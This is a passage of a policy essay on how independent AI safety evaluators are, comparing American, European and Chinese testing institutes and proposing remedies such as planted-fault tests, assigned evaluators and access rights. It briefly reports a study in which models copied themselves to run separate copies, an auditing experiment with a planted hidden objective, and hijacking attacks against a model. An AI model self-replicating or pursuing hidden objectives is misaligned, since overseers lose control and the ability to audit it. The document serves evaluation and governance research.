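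The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, publishes work that looks more like AISI's. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, released a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published similar frameworks, in which dangerous capabilities trigger stronger precautions. Chinese and Western scientists had also drawn up a list of red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024.

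### What the United States, the EU and China share

**Experts** in rival states overlap more in training than in employment. According to the *Global AI Talent Tracker* from the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of leading researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. Officials in China, the EU and the United States also read much of the same research, and all three nominated advisers to the first International AI Safety Report. Evaluators with a common education may miss the same dangers. But an American developer can't easily tempt a Chinese official with a job, though it could hire a tester from Brussels.

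**Funding** overlaps least. The American, European and Chinese governments pay for their own official bodies. Since 2017 Chinese law has put foreign nonprofits under police supervision, so a Western donor would struggle to set up a program in Beijing like the one that trains people for offices in Washington.

**Methods** overlap considerably because anyone can use a public test. When Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, it published scores on ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. CAISI also uses ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability from Carnegie Mellon University. Z.ai also reported results on Humanity's Last Exam, another American test, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as part of the test setup. A flaw in ExploitBench could therefore mislead testers on both sides of the rivalry.

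The three differ most in **access**. The EU can demand access to models on its market. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so Chinese regulators can't threaten to exclude them from the market. The American government delayed British testing of new models, and it is even less likely to let Chinese officials examine them before release.

The EU and the United States are also allies that trade heavily with each other, so the US government can put pressure on the EU in ways unrelated to AI. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The EU's AI Office may be hard for a developer to influence directly, but the developer's home government can offer and threaten more than the developer can.

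### What American testers found in Chinese models

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to test leading Chinese models and publish the results, as NIST explains. CAISI did the first four evaluations in the table on its own and the last with AISI.

| Model | Date | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Behind four American models on almost all of 19 benchmarks |
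| Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI | November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | July 2026 | Six months behind overall and about four months behind in hacking |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but far below the best American models |

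CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows what a tester from a rival state can add. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results. One was PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. DeepSeek's model trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by five percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but by 16 on PortBench. DeepSeek may have trained its model on public problems, or PortBench may require skills that the model lacks. Either way, a buyer who relied on the company's figures would have overestimated the model.

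CAISI doesn't avoid every shared weakness. It was still using SWE-bench Verified months after OpenAI advised everyone to stop.

The safety results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks. It also answered more sensitive questions about biology than American models did. But none of the 31 publicly available attacks that CAISI tried could hijack it into working for someone else. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A tester that only wanted to discredit Chinese companies would probably have left out these last two findings.

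### Testing without permission

CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 closely because Z.ai had published the model's weights. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers. Z.ai could not refuse access, watch the tests or withdraw the model after a harsh report, so CAISI had no reason to soften its findings to keep Z.ai's goodwill.

AISI used the same freedom in July 2026 to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran it ten times on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and got about as far on the network as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025,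 AISI had found gaps of six to ten months.

AISI and CAISI both judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Their agreement is some evidence for that judgment because they used largely different tasks, although CAISI ran its version of ExploitBench with AISI's Inspect software. They also serve allied governments that are both suspicious of Chinese technology. A similar result from an institute in a neutral country would be better evidence.

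Such an institute could afford the testing. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with the Anthropic models. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who repeated their request when DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task.

Developers still decide when this testing can start. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while partners it chose tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, but the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their estimate of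 the model's overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. If testers wait for the weights instead, any warning comes too late to stop the release, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Weights don't include the training data or the developer's internal records. Missing information can matter a great deal, as it did for the team that failed to find a planted objective in Marks and colleagues' experiment. CAISI tested the model that anyone can download and chose not to use Z.ai's own online service, the product that the company's customers use. It cautions that safety tests of that service might give different results.

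Open weights also help American testers more than Chinese ones. China's leading companies publish the weights of most of their best models, while the strongest American models are closed. American testers can therefore examine the weights of most of China's best models, but Chinese testers can do this only with weaker American models, such as Meta's Llama series or OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### What Chinese researchers found in American models

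The best-known Chinese test of an American model used open weights. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024) whether a model could copy itself without human help. OpenAI and Google had rated this risk as low for their own leading models. The Fudan researchers say they followed the companies' methods, but they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and a model from China's Alibaba. They gave each model software that let it plan and run commands on a computer, and counted a trial as a success if it ended with a separate copy running. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%.

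The result is less alarming than it sounds because each model ran on a computer where it could already reach its own files, and copying those is far easier than escaping from a developer's guarded servers. The study still shows that foreign researchers using a borrowed method can reach a different conclusion. The finding also reflected worse on the Chinese model than on the American one, so national rivalry doesn't explain it well.

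In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its framework to models from both countries, including closed models such as GPT-4o, which the researchers could only query from outside. No model crossed a red line, but most reached the yellow zone for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. In November 2025, Concordia AI used public benchmarks to compare 50 models from 15 Chinese, American and European developers. These research findings do not carry the authority of a Chinese regulator.

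### When each state protects its own companies

Every large power has national champions, companies that it hopes will lead the world. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes CAISI under its new name, lists among its duties both testing American and "adversary" systems and defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An agency with both jobs would be in an awkward position if its own tests gave foreign governments a reason to regulate an American model.

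In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha stood to benefit. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, was a prominent critic of strict rules. The final law still imposed binding duties on makers of these models.

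In China, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Z.ai in March 2025, so officials who punished the company would hurt other parts of the state. Chinese companies' claims may also go unchecked at home. The security firm 360 said in June 2026 that its system for finding software flaws had matched Anthropic's Mythos, but Baptista and Chen reported that nobody had independently verified this. But Chinese regulators do not always spare large companies. They stopped the financial firm Ant Group from selling shares in 2020 and fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the next year.

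A government that favours its national champion for its own reasons is not captured in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the company did not cause the policy. The policy could still affect a test report in the same way that capture would.

Defenders of rivalry can reasonably reply that if every regulator is soft only on its own country's companies, each model still faces foreign regulators who are not. Suppose that three regulators each miss or hide 80% of the dangers in domestic models but only 20% of those in foreign ones. If their failures are independent, all three fail to report a given danger in a model from one of their countries only 3.2% of the time. Capture of each regulator by its own country's companies would then do little harm under the any-alarm rule.

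But the reply depends on the foreign regulators' access to the model. If the two foreign regulators see so little of it that they miss 90% of its dangers, all three regulators fail in 65% of cases. Foreign testers are in roughly this position when a closed model is available only in its home country.

Rivalry can also create a shared influence on governments. A developer in any of the three places can tell its government that strict testing would hand the lead to a competitor abroad, so each government hears much the same argument for leniency even if the companies don't coordinate. President Trump gave a similar reason in September 2026, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments may therefore have the same reason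 to be lenient with their own models, even if they are eager to expose flaws in each other's.

### Whether anyone believes a rival

The American government used CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation to promote American AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation made clear that American AI dominates, as MeriTalk reported. He also called reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted", according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Someone who already distrusted Washington could easily have ignored the evaluation's measurements because of these remarks.

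Chinese warnings have the same problem. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which the US government had just allowed it to sell in China again. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor. The regulator published no test results, so outsiders could not tell whether it was acting on a security concern or using the warning in the trade dispute.

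A simple calculation shows how much harm hostility does. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw, and the home regulator seldom criticizes its national champion while the rival state's regulator criticizes it freely.

| | Home regulator | Rival regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Warns about a flawed model | 50% of the time | 95% of the time |
| Warns about a sound model | 2% of the time | 40% of the time |
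| Chance of a flaw after a warning | 86% | 37% |
| Chance of a flaw if it gives no warning | 11% | 2% |

A rival state's regulator raises so many false alarms that its warning about a model is weak evidence. But if it has tested the model properly and reports no problems, that is strong evidence that the model is sound. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking therefore deserves more trust than the same claim would from Z.ai, the model's developer.

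A rival state can overcome distrust by publishing evidence that others can check. An institute in Singapore or Kenya could repeat a test of an open-weight model, but if the model is closed, outsiders may have to choose between the rival's accusation and the developer's denial.

Rival states look for the faults in each other's models that matter to them politically, which are not necessarily the ones that matter for public safety. TC260 puts political content first among the risks companies must test for, and in its first DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. If both governments valued the same dangerous capability, such as an ability to break into foreign networks, neither would have much reason to campaign against it.

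### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the agreement, which are nearly identical except that the White House text has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI".

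US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Sharing reporting standards would reduce their independence only slightly, but also sharing test questions or simulated networks would remove one of the main benefits of their rivalry.

Incident reports are safer to share, because they give each side evidence it would not otherwise have. The German investigator wrongly cleared thalidomide because he didn't know that the United States was still withholding approval. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be one likely trigger for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects alerts to focus on serious harm, such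 as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo adds that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. An alert would then often begin with the developer's account, and a developer that played down an incident at home would also mislead the foreign government.

The greater danger is that private warnings replace public ones. Laffont cautioned that regulators who supervise each other can trade favours. Suppose American testers find a serious flaw in a Chinese model, and Chinese testers find one in an American model. Each government could tell the other through the channel and agree to say nothing more, which would protect both developers. Both flaws might get fixed, but customers and other regulators would not hear about them. There is no evidence of such a bargain, and the experts VOA interviewed have modest expectations. Sam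 Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is for the two sides to discuss how they see the risks.

As of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The confidentiality rules will matter most to third countries, because those rules determine whether a government that learns of a dangerous model through the channel may warn anyone else.

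## Ways to measure and reduce the overlap

Rival states share few suppliers, but their independence comes with distrust. Allied institutes can't copy that independence, so they would have to find out what they share and decide which parts to change.

### Counting shared suppliers

The cheapest measure is a table of institutes and their suppliers. This invented example has three institutes:

| Supplier | Institute A | Institute B | Institute C |
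|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluation firm | Yes | Yes | No |
| A set of test questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A training fellowship | Yes | No | Yes |
| A developer that grants access voluntarily | Yes | Yes | No |

Institutes A and B share three of the four suppliers, an overlap of 75%. A and C share two (50%), and B and C share one (25%). The rows also show that all three institutes use the same test questions, so anyone who weakened those questions would affect the whole group.

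A real table for AISI and CAISI would list OpenAI as a former employer of senior staff at both, Inspect as shared software, and voluntary agreements with some of the same developers. It would list a different government as the funder of each.

Supplier overlap is only a proxy for the risk that institutes will fail together. The percentages give a shared fellowship as much weight as a shared test, although a shared test is more likely to cause shared mistakes. The table can also omit sharing further up the chain, for example if two institutes hire different evaluation firms that use the same AI model as a grader. Institutes with no supplier in common can still miss the same danger because it is hard for anyone to find, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts.

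### A test with planted faults

Researchers could measure the overlap more directly by planting known faults in AI models, asking two institutes to look for them separately, and recording which faults each institute missed.

Suppose researchers plant 40 faults, two institutes each miss 12 of them (30%), and nine of the missed faults are the same. If their misses were independent, the expected number missed by both would be 3.6, or 9% of the 40.

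| | B finds the fault | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A finds the fault | 25 | 3 |
| A misses it | 3 | 9 |

When both institutes miss the same share of faults, the correlation between their misses is:

(share both miss − miss rate²) / (miss rate × (1 − miss rate))

Here the correlation is (0.225 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.64. A correlation of 0 would mean the misses were unrelated, and 1 would mean the institutes missed exactly the same faults.

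If the misses were unrelated, two institutes that each missed 12 of 40 faults would have nine or more misses in common only about once in 7,500 tests. But 40 faults are too few to measure the correlation precisely. It could be from about 0.4 to 0.9, and halving that range would take roughly four times as many faults.

The test also can't explain why the institutes missed the same faults. Repeating it at a third institute with different suppliers could help. If that institute also missed most of the nine faults, they were probably hard to find. If it found most of them, the first two institutes' shared suppliers would be a more likely cause.

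Marks and colleagues showed, in an experiment with a hidden objective, that researchers can plant a fault that challenges skilled auditors. Kalkar and colleagues propose testing evaluators' skills much as forensic laboratories test their staff, and hiding some of the tests among routine work so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests. They want to use the tests to certify individual evaluators, but the results could also reveal which faults several institutes miss.

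The work would be expensive. Suppose one person needs two weeks to plant and check each fault, and each institute spends one person-week looking for it. Forty faults would then take 160 person-weeks, or about three years of one person's work. At the typical salary of $195,200 that IFP assumed for CAISI, this would cost about $600,000 before computing costs, or 4% of CAISI's 2026 budget. The time may be harder to spare than the money, because people who can plant a convincing fault could be testing real models instead.

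Planted faults are much better for measuring shared error than shared capture. No developer loses a sale when an institute reports a planted fault, so an institute that softens its reports on real products has no reason to soften its report on a planted fault. To detect capture, someone would have to repeat parts of real evaluations and compare the results with what the institute reported. Economists have checked the work of pollution auditors in India this way.

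### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private auditor whom the factory chooses and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that changed this arrangement.

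The old system already barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it let the regulator ban firms that filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Roughly half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

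- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, who never audited these factories themselves, to repeat 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

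Late in the second year, the researchers also re-checked a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. The researchers found that 59% did.

The new system made reports much more accurate, though it did not end false reporting.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
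| Particulate readings that auditors reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit in the re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Some firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution when the researchers had assigned and paid them and the factory could not replace them, so the improvement did not come simply from picking more honest firms.

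About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters had cut their water pollution. That estimate depends partly on extreme readings from a few factories under the old system, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories just above the limit therefore had little reason to fear an honest report.

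The researchers tested all four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

### How far the result applies to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when someone other than the audited company chooses them, pays them and checks their work. The effect could be weaker for AI evaluations. A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, while many AI evaluations have no agreed scale. Re-checkers typically repeated the pollution readings within about ten days, but re-checking an AI evaluation is useful only if the developer keeps the same version of the model available.

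Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. There are only a handful of leading AI evaluators, so a random draw could easily pick one that lacks the right skills or has recently worked for the developer. Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory down, whereas AISI can't stop a developer from selling a model.

The experiment studied auditors who bent their reports for separate clients, not one influence acting on many auditors. Paying auditors centrally ends their financial dependence on separate clients but makes them all depend on the same fund. In Gujarat the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves, but companies and politicians would have more reason to try to influence a permanent fund. Duflo and colleagues also warn that over a longer period the people who re-check the audits might start to collude with the auditors.

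### A levy and assigned evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a permanent fund for AI evaluation. The law would require companies to pay into it in advance, with fees based on how much work their systems require. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, and neither the evaluators nor the companies would have a role in governing it. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but it could not pick its own. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

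This plan differs from the Gujarat experiment in two ways. A committee would choose among competing bids or rotate the work among qualified evaluators, instead of drawing lots. Evaluators would also be paid for completing stages of the work, with no bonus for accuracy. Choosing on merit makes sense when few evaluators have the necessary skills, but it gives the committee discretion that a developer could try to influence. Drawing lots among all the bidders who met the required standard would leave less room for influence.

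Levies of this kind exist in other industries. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews of their products since 1992, and public companies fund the body that oversees their auditors. Brundage and colleagues list a levy among several options for AI but do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But if one insurer paid most evaluators, those evaluators would again share a funder.

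A levy would also slow the work down. Bids and objections take time, and a newly assigned evaluator has to learn how the developer's systems work. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading company's model releases at about two months. If choosing an evaluator and learning the systems took three weeks each, less than three weeks would remain for testing before the next release. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to get to know a client. Longer assignments would save time but also let evaluators and developers grow closer.

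### A legal right of access

A legal right to test, like the one the EU's AI Office has for models on the European market, would make it much harder for a developer to punish testers by cutting off their access.

Kalkar and colleagues describe how such a right could work for private evaluators. The evaluator would write a plan stating what it needed to see and why, and an oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. The company could propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision if they still disagreed. If important evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

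A right of access doesn't keep test questions secret. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often won't promise to keep evaluation data out of training, and recommend secure test environments that companies can't observe. Anthropic and AISI have taken part in a trial of this idea, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

A legal right to access also has drawbacks. Disputes delay testing, and an institute that spends more on lawyers and secure facilities can afford fewer testers. Developers might also stop volunteering information that the law doesn't require. If a single arbitrator settled all disputes, evaluators would have another dependency in common, because one ruling that interpreted the right narrowly could restrict what they all see.

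### Government teams and private tests

An institute with its own testers does not inherit the mistakes of an outside evaluation firm. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized nonprofits and government institutes employ a total of only a few hundred full-time staff to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. If ten countries divided 300 such staff equally, each would have 30 people to cover every danger from hacking to biological weapons.

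A more realistic aim would be for two institutes in different countries to build strong teams for each major danger, since a second independent check provides most of the protection. Both teams might still recruit from the same developers.

Institutes could also reduce the overlap by using private test questions, which require fewer people than a complete team. But someone has to check that each set of questions measures what it is supposed to, so ten sets take ten times as much checking as one. Using a smaller private set alongside a common one would take less work and still let institutes compare results.

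The new funding proposals could increase the overlap. The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would pay for methods that anyone could reuse, and a standards body would approve testing methods. Both would help new evaluators enter the field, but more evaluators would then rely on the same tests.

Institutes could repeat the planted-fault test to find out whether private questions helped. Suppose their new tests are less polished, so each institute misses 14 of the 40 faults instead of 12, but only five of the missed faults are shared instead of nine. Under the any-alarm rule, the number of faults that escape falls from nine to five, even though each institute finds fewer. Under the weakest-link rule, the change does harm because the number of faults missed by at least one institute rises from 15 to 23.

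### Limits on job moves

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. They recognize that a long wait could exclude too many of the few available experts. In that case, someone who recently worked for a developer could work on a narrow technical part of its audit but not lead it. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they assess. Kalkar and colleagues would also exclude evaluators whose immediate family hold such shares.

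Specialists' knowledge goes out of date during waiting periods. If a company releases a model every two months, a specialist who waits a year before testing its products will have missed about six releases. Limits on later jobs in industry could also discourage people who want to work in government only briefly. The benefit of such limits is uncertain, since US government financial lawyers who later joined private firms had generally been tougher in office than those who did not.

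Cooling-off periods address loyalty to an employer but not a shared outlook. Kalkar and colleagues relay a warning that evaluators and developers' staff belong to the same social circles and think alike about AI risks, which could create an ideological "monoculture". They want evaluation teams to include people from other fields, such as experts on the workplaces where companies use AI. Like recruits from nuclear safety, these people would take time to train.

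### Several funders

An evaluator with several funders can keep operating if it loses one. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields typically treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator would need at least seven clients to stay within a 15% limit and at least ten to stay within a 10% limit. There may not be enough leading developers for that, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Evaluators could also work for other kinds of company.

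Having more funders adds little independence if they all want the same thing. Three donors with the same view of AI might choose much the same people as one donor would. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, whose interests often conflict. Separate committees assess its research independently of both. An AI evaluator could copy this arrangement, but its staff would spend more time on applications and reports, and funders who disagreed could delay its work.

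### Protection for people who disagree

If testers can safely object when a director softens a report, an institute has its own any-alarm rule, as the FDA did when any of three reviewers could hold up thalidomide. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, supports legal protection for whistleblowers and "safe harbors" that shield outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would limit such shields to auditors who follow established good practice. They also suggest rewarding developers' employees who reveal that a company has withheld information from an audit.

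Protections for dissent take fewer experts away from testing than most of the other remedies do. They can still delay reports while managers deal with objections, some of which will be mistaken. Developers may also share less if they expect leaks. The protections work mainly against pressure on staff, because staff can't object to a flaw in a shared test if none of them has noticed it.
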